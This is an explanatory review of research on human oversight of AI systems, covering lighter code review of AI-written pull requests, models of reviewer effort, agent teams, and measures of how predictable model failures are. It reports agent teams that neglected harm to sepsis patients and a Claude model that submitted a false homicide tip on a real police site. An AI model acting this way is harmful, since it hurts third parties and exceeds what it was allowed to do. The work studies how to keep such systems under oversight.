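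| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, about 65, up from 39, but couldn't keep up with the volume.

The reason seems to have been more a shortage of reviewers' time than complacent trust in AI. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first review.

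*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. Since both fell, reviewers may have been giving less attention to all code, although some of the "other" code may have come from AI tools that left no trace.

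None of these figures isolates the effect of a more capable model. Three new Claude models came out during the period He and colleagues studied, but the researchers couldn't separate their effects from the general growth in AI use. When they tested a made-up release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### What a revert rate can reveal

Despite the lighter review, the share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would have reverted much more code if a lot of it had been obviously broken. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people no longer looked for.

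But a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than fix it. The revert rate therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain. If people spend less time looking at code after it merges, they may find fewer defects, so the revert rate could fall while the code gets worse.

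The number of failures can also grow while their share stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, but this test didn't check whether the fix concerned the same files.

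A revert rate also doesn't reflect severity. Suppose a company reverts 100 of its 10,000 changes, and two of the reverted changes exposed customers' data. If four more changes expose data and are reverted, the number of exposures triples, but the revert rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%. The company could learn more by having experts carefully re-examine a random sample of merged changes to estimate how many errors its usual reviewers miss.

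### The argument that supervising agents erodes skill

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe, and that the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Because the agent does most of the work, people also get out of practice, much as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would.

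They then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train agents, like chatbots, on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people pay less attention as requests accumulate, at least within a session. Lasting loss of skill is less certain, since Polish endoscopists appeared to do worse without AI after using it, but Norwegian endoscopists didn't. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues say that more capable automation makes it harder for people to intervene, but they don't compare people supervising stronger agents with people supervising weaker ones.

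People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but it will probably be harder. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise, though it isn't clear whether they catch more errors as a result.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the agent and the workplace. Developers could group related actions for users to review together, and require explicit approval only for consequential ones. Employers could have people regularly do the work without AI, rotate reviewers, and make sure that the person approving a change doesn't benefit from its approval. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss one a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is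 workplace surveillance, and that employers might misuse the data to judge performance.

### Teams of agents

A company without enough human reviewers might have agents check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with five Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

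In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The team using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

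A second task did not repeat this apparent pattern of stronger models making worse teams. When the agents built a program to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that there is no clear trend with capability. The gaps compare each team with a single agent using the same model, so they don't show whether a team of stronger agents is safer than a team of weaker ones.

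The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

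Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The safety lead made testing and fixing more common, and the written requirements seem to have made the agents' decisions more cautious.

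Both tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. The experiment had no human supervisors, so it doesn't measure a joint failure rate. But it shows that a supervisor can't safely predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves alone, and that adding more AI reviewers may not make up for missing human ones.

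### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes nobody checks an agent's action until long afterwards. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached the department.

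*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and states that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

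Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so the incident isn't evidence that greater capability causes such mistakes. A stronger model might have known not to submit the form, or might have written a tip convincing enough to waste detectives' time. The incident is better evidence of slow detection, which the joint failure rate leaves out. An agent that makes the same mistake once a day will make it 81 times if nobody notices for 81 days, but only twice if someone notices within two days. A better agent that makes it once every ten days will still make it about eight times if nobody notices for 81 days.

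## A meta-analysis and two mathematical models of when a stronger model helps

Pilots, recruiters, nurses and programmers do such different work that a finding about one group may not hold for another, but a meta-analysis can look for patterns across many kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

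The experiments produced 370 results on different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of +0.5 means the pair did half a standard deviation better than the alternative.

| Pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
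| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the first two rows, as in these researchers' larger 2026 review, people did better with an AI than without one, but the pair did worse than its stronger member would have done alone.

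People gained more from an AI that outperformed them. Compared with the person alone, the pair's gain was about 0.46 where the person was better and 0.74 where the AI was better. The drop from +0.46 to −0.54 doesn't show that a stronger AI makes the pair worse, because the first figure compares the pair with a person and the second compares it with an AI.

Neither set of figures compares a stronger model with a weaker one. They come from experiments with different people and tasks, and an AI can outperform its partner because the AI is good or because the partner is bad. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which the AI was equally accurate, at 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that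 people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than their stronger member when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). With only 34 results for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Results varied so much between experiments that the overall average is a poor guide to how any particular pair will do.

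The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of 30 tasks, and only ten of the papers included feedback on whether people had been right. Pairs tended to beat their stronger member when people had both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers (+0.30), and did clearly worse when people had explanations without feedback (−0.31). The first figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else could explain the difference. Still, people who use a model for months and find out when it was wrong may do better than the meta-analysis suggests. This may not apply to people who rarely find out,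 such as a programmer whose security hole nobody has discovered.

### Leaving the person out

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, on the measures the researchers chose, using either the person or the AI alone would have been better on average, which means removing the person where the AI is better.

The formula for the joint failure rate shows when this would help. If nobody checks a model, all its errors get through, but nobody spoils its correct outputs either, so the joint failure rate equals the model's error rate q. A person who misses a share m of the errors and spoils a share o of the correct outputs lowers the failure rate only if

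q·(1 − m) > (1 − q)·o

The person has to catch AI errors more often than they spoil correct outputs. The radiologists who read knee scans caught an AI error in about 13% of cases but spoiled a correct output in 16%, whereas the endoscopists caught an error in about 11% and spoiled a correct output in about 4%.

As a model improves, a checker has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. A checker who catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs adds more errors than they remove once the model is wrong on fewer than about 1.2% of tasks. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the checker still reduces total harm until the model is wrong on only about 0.12% of tasks. A checker who never spoils a correct output always lowers the failure rate, although the improvement may not be worth their salary.

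### Dividing the cases between people and an AI

An organisation can vary its choice from case to case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a division of labour in which an AI handles the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the radiology experiment.

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for every right answer, as well as a chance to win $20.

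People who saw these probabilities were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But which did better depended on the probability the AI gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

In September, the researchers tested several arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

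| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
| AI judges confident cases, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI judges confident cases, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best and cut the human time per statement by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made no significant difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case rather than from people and the AI working on the same one.

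People did put in less effort when the AI sounded sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this only slightly reduced the quality of people's own evidence. People's overconfidence in themselves did more damage. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

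Agarwal and colleagues also predicted the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran Sol with web search on 5,000 of the statements, then used the earlier experiment to estimate how people would respond to its probabilities.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
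| Share of cases given to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The stronger model makes the pair much safer, reducing the share of wrong answers from about 26% to 17%. But it also makes people less useful, because the best division of cases is barely more accurate than Sol alone. The real advantage of keeping people may be even smaller, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

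This prediction assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model it comes from. Automation complacency would violate that assumption. Someone who has watched Sol get hundreds of statements right might check a statement less carefully even when Sol rates it at 50%. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because all the participants used the same AI.

Dividing the cases also removes the human check where the model is most confident, so it is safe only if that confidence is well calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues had about 42,000 statements with known answers to calibrate it on. A hospital with a new model and few confirmed diagnoses wouldn't have that advantage. Even perfect calibration may not be enough, because answers given with 95% confidence would be wrong one time in 20, which is tolerable for trivia but not for drug doses. The researchers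 chose their cut-offs to maximise the number of right answers, counting every mistake equally. If some mistakes were much worse than others, it might be worth having a person check cases where the model is very confident.

### Trading care for volume

The participants in the fact-checking experiment had a fixed number of statements to judge. Many workers have more to do than they can finish, so any time they save on one task goes to another. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang, presents a mathematical model of such workers.

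In the model, a worker spends a fixed time t0 setting up each project, and an AI then attempts it. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the AI's scale, measured as the logarithm of its size or computing power, and α is how much scale helps with this kind of project. The worker then spends time t reviewing the result, and fixes a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The project as a whole succeeds with probability

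1 − e^(−αs − t)

In the formula for the joint failure rate, the AI's error rate q is e^(−αs), the miss rate m is e^(−t), and o is zero because the worker never spoils a correct output.

The worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects per hour as possible. A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best choice satisfies

t + t0 + 1 = e^(αs + t)

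unless the AI is so good that reviewing its work is a waste of time, in which case t is zero.

Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time (t0 = 1). A worker without AI spends another 1.15 units on each project after setup and achieves 0.318 successes per unit of time. Now suppose the worker gets an AI that succeeds on 18% of projects alone (αs = 0.2). A worker who judges this AI correctly reduces the time after setup to 0.85 units and achieves 0.351 successes per unit of time. A worker who overrates the AI so much that they stop reviewing its work achieves only 0.181, far below the 0.318 they achieved without it.

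With these numbers, the worker stops reviewing once they believe the AI succeeds at least half the time. If it actually succeeds less than 32% of the time, they would have been better off without it. Qi and Wang prove more generally that if workers overrate α by a large enough factor, successes per hour rise at first as the AI improves, then fall below what the worker could achieve alone, and later recover. This pattern is the scaling paradox in the paper's title. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from a better one, but less than they could.

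The paradox only affects fairly weak AIs. With an AI that succeeds on 85% of projects, a worker who never reviews anything achieves 0.85 successes per unit of time. Never reviewing is the right choice for such an AI in this model, so overrating it does no harm. Qi and Wang call this range the "Artificial General Intelligence" regime, even though, when t0 is 1, it starts with an AI that fails on half its projects.

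Their results concern successes per hour, but how often projects fail matters more for safety. Solving their equation for the review time gives a less comforting answer on that measure. The figures below come from that solution, again with t0 equal to 1 and a worker who judges the AI correctly.

| AI's success rate alone | Review time | Success per project | Successes per unit of time | Failures per unit of time |
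|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 18% | 0.85 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 33% | 0.53 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

As the AI goes from useless to succeeding on half its projects, the joint failure rate rises from 32% to 50%, even though the worker is never mistaken about the AI. When the AI's error rate first falls, from 100% to 82%, the share of its errors that the worker misses rises from 32% to 43%. The worker takes less care with each project, which makes each more likely to fail, but completes enough extra projects to come out ahead. The failure rate falls below its original level only when the AI succeeds on more than 68% of projects by itself.

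The worker in this model can be careless because a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. Adding a penalty for failure lowers the failure rate but doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, and the worker fully accounts for this. Solving the model again under this assumption shows that if the AI is wrong on 20% of projects, the worker reviews them carefully enough that only 2.4% fail. If the AI is wrong on only 5%, the worker no longer finds review worthwhile, and 5% fail. The better AI roughly doubles the joint failure rate, but the worker also completes about three times as many projects, so the net benefit per hour about doubles too. Whether this is an improvement depends on who is harmed by the extra failures and whether nine times is the right weight.

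This result holds only if there is always another project worth starting. A radiologist who has 50 scans to read in a day and nothing else to do with the time has no reason to hurry when the AI improves, so the review time stays the same and the failure rate can only fall. The software company that told its engineers to double their output was closer to Qi and Wang's model, because its pull requests grew faster in number than its reviewers.

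Qi and Wang also assume that a failed attempt is equally easy to fix whichever AI produced it. If stronger models make errors that are harder to spot, as some of the experiments on persuasive wrong answers suggest, reviewers would catch fewer of them in the same amount of time. But a stronger model might also explain its work better and make review faster.

In the model, the firm pays for the AI each time a worker starts a project, so it prefers fewer projects with more review than workers choose. Workers who overrate the AI move further from what the firm wants, while those who slightly underrate it may increase profits by checking more. Qi and Wang suggest charging workers part of the AI's cost to encourage them to review each project for longer, although workers stop using the AI if the charge is too high. They also recommend telling workers how often the AI fails at the tasks they do.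 This would prevent the paradox, but workers would still take on more projects and review each one less, since they do so even when they know exactly how good the AI is.

Some companies do nearly the opposite. Qi and Wang cite press reports of firms that judge employees partly by how much they use AI, which encourages employees to rely on it whether or not it is good enough.

### Counting the same evidence twice

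Workers in Qi and Wang's model miss errors because they spend less time on review. Kong and colleagues show how a worker can become less accurate without putting in less effort, by double-counting evidence as the radiologists did.

In this model, a question has two equally likely answers, and the evidence about it consists of separate clues. The worker's evidence has strength τH and the AI's has strength τA. A worker or AI with evidence of strength τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a τ of 0 they are guessing, and with a τ of 1 they are right 76% of the time. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the worker already has.

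A worker who ignores this overlap simply adds the AI's evidence to their own, after multiplying it by their trust in the AI, β. A β of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value, and a β of 0.5 means giving it half as much weight. The worker is then right with probability Φ(r), where

r = (τH + β·τA) / √(2·[τH + β·(β + 2λ)·τA])

The overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always makes the worker less accurate.

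For such a worker, a stronger AI can lower accuracy only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. This requires the worker to already have more than half of the AI's clues if they trust it fully, or more than three-quarters if they trust it half as much. Some distrust therefore protects people who double-count, but it also reduces how much they benefit from an AI that offers new information.

Suppose τH is 1, β is 1 and λ is 0.8. The worker alone is right 76.0% of the time. As the AI's evidence grows stronger, the worker's accuracy falls to a low of 75.4% when τA is 0.23, where the AI alone would be right 63% of the time. Accuracy then rises, returning to 76.0% when τA is 0.6. Once τA passes about 1.16, the AI does better alone than with the worker.

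In this example, replacing a useless AI with a poor one slightly lowers the worker's accuracy, and replacing a poor AI with a good one raises it. The formula implies that, for any level of trust, accuracy stops falling before the AI's evidence is half as strong as the worker's. The loss is also small. Even if the worker already has all of the AI's clues, accuracy with full trust never drops below 74.8%. In Kong and colleagues' model, then, a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate, but only when the AI is still much less capable than the worker.

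The model still applies to good AIs, because even a good AI can have little to add in a particular case, as the radiologists' AI did when it gave a middling probability.

The model also shows why a weaker AI might sometimes help more than a stronger one. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring has suggested that a slightly weaker AI could improve a team's performance if it learned from information the person doesn't already have. Suppose again that the worker is right 76% of the time alone and trusts the AI fully. An AI that is also right 76% of the time, but has 80% of its clues in common with the worker, raises the worker's accuracy to 77.2%. An AI that is right only 69% of the time, but has no clues in common with the worker, raises it to 80.7%. The weaker AI helps more because its evidence is new to the worker, so a stronger AI with equally independent evidence would help even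 more.

### Two AIs on the same set of questions

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The experimenters randomly gave each worker either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 answers from 315 workers, taken from the part of the experiment in which people answered a question alone, saw the AI's response, and then gave a final answer.

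Seeing the AI's response raised the share of right answers from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points.

| | Llama-3.1-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Worker with AI | 79.5% | 85.1% |
| Joint failure rate | 20.5% | 14.9% |

The same kind of people answered questions from the same set with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, so the results compare a stronger model with a weaker one. GPT-4o made 46% fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8b, and the joint failure rate was 27% lower with it. Looking only for synergy would give the opposite impression, because workers using Llama-3.1-8b roughly matched that model alone, while workers using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

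Kong and colleagues included only cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, so the table doesn't show whether the models behaved differently when they didn't commit to one. Wrong answers to test questions also have no serious consequences and all count the same, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger model's remaining errors would be more dangerous in real use.

The workers relied too little on the AI. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. When GPT-4o's answer differed from a worker's first answer, the worker switched to it 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers based on the worker's confidence and how often the AI got that question right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

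With Llama-3.1-8b, however, the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which wasn't possible with the rule. If so, telling everyone to trust AI more would help people using the strong model and hurt people using the weak one.

The experiment gives little reason to worry about double-counting on questions like these. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. Given how little these workers trusted the AI, the overlap would have to exceed 0.86 before a stronger AI could do harm, even if they ignored it completely, which they appear not to have done. Overlap was higher in mathematics, at about 0.20, but far below that level. It could be much higher when a person and an AI look at the same image, and Kong and colleagues suggest using their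 method to measure it among radiologists reading X-rays.

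## Measuring how predictable a model's failures are before release

ChatBench needed thousands of answers from its workers to show that the stronger model made the joint system safer. Developers usually test a new model by itself before release, and its accuracy gets the most attention. But the more accurate of two models can make the joint system less safe.

Suppose Model A gets 95 of 100 tasks right, and its five errors fall at random. Users can't tell which answers are wrong, so they accept them all, and five tasks end up wrong. Model B gets 92 right, but seven of its eight errors fall among ten tasks that users can recognise, such as questions about very recent events. Users give those ten tasks to a person, who gets one wrong. They accept Model B's other answers, which include its eighth error, so only two tasks end up wrong.

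Using Model B this way takes a person's time, but spending the same time on Model A wouldn't help. If the person took ten of Model A's tasks at random, they would make one error and Model A would make an average of 4.5 on the other 90, for a total of 5.5. Model A would have to be 98% accurate to match Model B's result.

Model B loses its advantage if users can't recognise the risky tasks. If they spot a share r of them, the number of tasks that end up wrong is

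1 + 7·(1 − r) + 10·r·0.1 = 8 − 6r

This is 2 if they spot every risky task, 5 if they spot half of them (no better than Model A), and 8 if they spot none. A developer comparing the two models therefore needs to know how predictable their failures are as well as how accurate they are.

### Scores for forecasts

To measure how predictable a model's failures are, a user, a second model, or the model itself forecasts the probability c that the model will be right on each task. The outcome y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses three common scores for such forecasts.

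The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts over N tasks, so 0 is perfect:

Brier score = (1/N)·Σ (c − y)²

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model gets right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it gets wrong. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for guesses:

AUROC = (pairs with the higher forecast on the right answer + half of all ties) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

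To find the calibration error, testers sort the tasks into groups with similar forecasts. In each group b, which contains n_b tasks, they compare the average forecast with the share the model got right:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|share right in b − average forecast in b|

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, add a curve that is closer to how people use forecasts. A user accepts the model's answer only when the forecast is above some threshold, and handles the remaining tasks another way. Raising the threshold lowers the share of tasks accepted and, if the forecasts are any good, the error rate among them. The researchers then measure how many tasks a user can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit.

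The table applies these scores to the two models, assuming the best possible forecasts. For Model A, the forecast is 95% for every task. For Model B, it is 30% for the ten risky tasks and about 99% for the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Share of tasks users can accept with at most 2% errors | 0% | 90% |
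| Tasks that end up wrong, per 100 | 5 | 2 |

Both models have perfect calibration, so a developer who reported only calibration would miss the difference between them. AUROC shows the difference but ignores how many errors there are. The Brier score depends on both the predictability and the number of errors. A model with 99% accuracy and scattered errors would have a Brier score of 0.010, better than Model B's, although nobody could foresee its errors. It would also be safer than Model B, with one failure per 100 tasks instead of two. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a predictability score is only useful alongside accuracy.

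### Forecasts by people

Users are the most natural people to forecast a model's failures, because they decide which answers to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, with the model's explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 (guessing scores 0.5). The probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

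The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the model's confidence, which probably made that confidence look more informative. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the models are old.

In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their estimates of whether an answer was correct improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that an answer with low confidence began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". The researchers simulated this match by selecting from people's responses to explanations with different wordings. If the improvement also occurs in actual use, a developer could make a model's failures more predictable without changing its answers.

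*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts and 15 language models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from studies published after March 2025, and the models couldn't search the web. Experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26%.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings, but it stayed at around 20% regardless of the models' own ratings of feasibility or confidence. A laboratory deciding which of a model's predictions to trust would therefore do better to use an expert's feasibility ratings than the model's own ratings.

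The experts rated the questions rather than the models, so their ratings are useful only where models and people struggle with the same things. That seems to have been true here, unlike in some of the studies of difficulty concordance. The safe zone, where experts were right 80% of the time, was also small. It can have held at most about a fifth of their ratings, since they averaged about 20% overall.

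### Forecasts by a second model

Asking people to predict whether a model will get thousands of questions right is slow, so some researchers train a second program, called an assessor, to do it. The assessor learns from the model's successes and failures on earlier questions, then predicts how the model will do on new ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a choice like the one between Models A and B. In their example, a self-driving system that often fails at night is safer than one that performs better on average but fails at random, because a person can take over at night.

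PredictaBoard tests language models paired with assessors, which predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 models, using difficult exam questions. Most assessors had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is no better than chance, and only a few came near 0.7. When the researchers allowed errors on 20% of accepted questions, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions. That share fell sharply at a limit of 10%, and was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%. Results were worse on a benchmark the assessors hadn't trained on.

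More informative descriptions of the questions make better forecasts possible. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method in which a language model rates every question on 18 scales. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and how unusual the question is. Each runs from 0 to "5 or more", with written examples of every level. An assessor then learns how often a model succeeds at each combination of demands, and also uses a rating of how easy the answer is to guess.

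The researchers applied this to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table gives the assessor's AUROC for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| | Model's accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 16% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
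| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose with every model, but predictability rose only up to GPT-4o and then fell with o1, especially on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the strongest models' lower predictability scores mainly to a shortage of very hard questions, so o1's failures may not be inherently harder to predict.

The user's selectivity determines whether o1's lower AUROC cancels out its higher accuracy. We can estimate this from the last column by assuming that forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A user who accepts the half of the answers with the highest forecasts gets about 9% errors with GPT-4o and 8% with o1. A user who accepts only the top 30% gets about 5.4% and 5.9%, respectively. So o1 is better for someone who relies on the model for most tasks, but the two are about equal for someone who rarely does. These figures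 don't account for how well the user handles the other tasks.

*Nature* has since published a version of this research. Microsoft's article about it, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the same as accuracy. Always predicting that GPT-4o will answer correctly would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

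### The model's own confidence

Users can also ask the model how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this with agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research tasks that required browsing and handling files, and on 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The agents attempted every task five times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

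Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. AUROC generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The newer models' confidence was therefore closer to their average success rate, but it wasn't consistently better at showing which tasks had failed. A user who sees good calibration figures could easily assume that the model's confidence also identifies failed tasks reliably, as the example of Model A shows.

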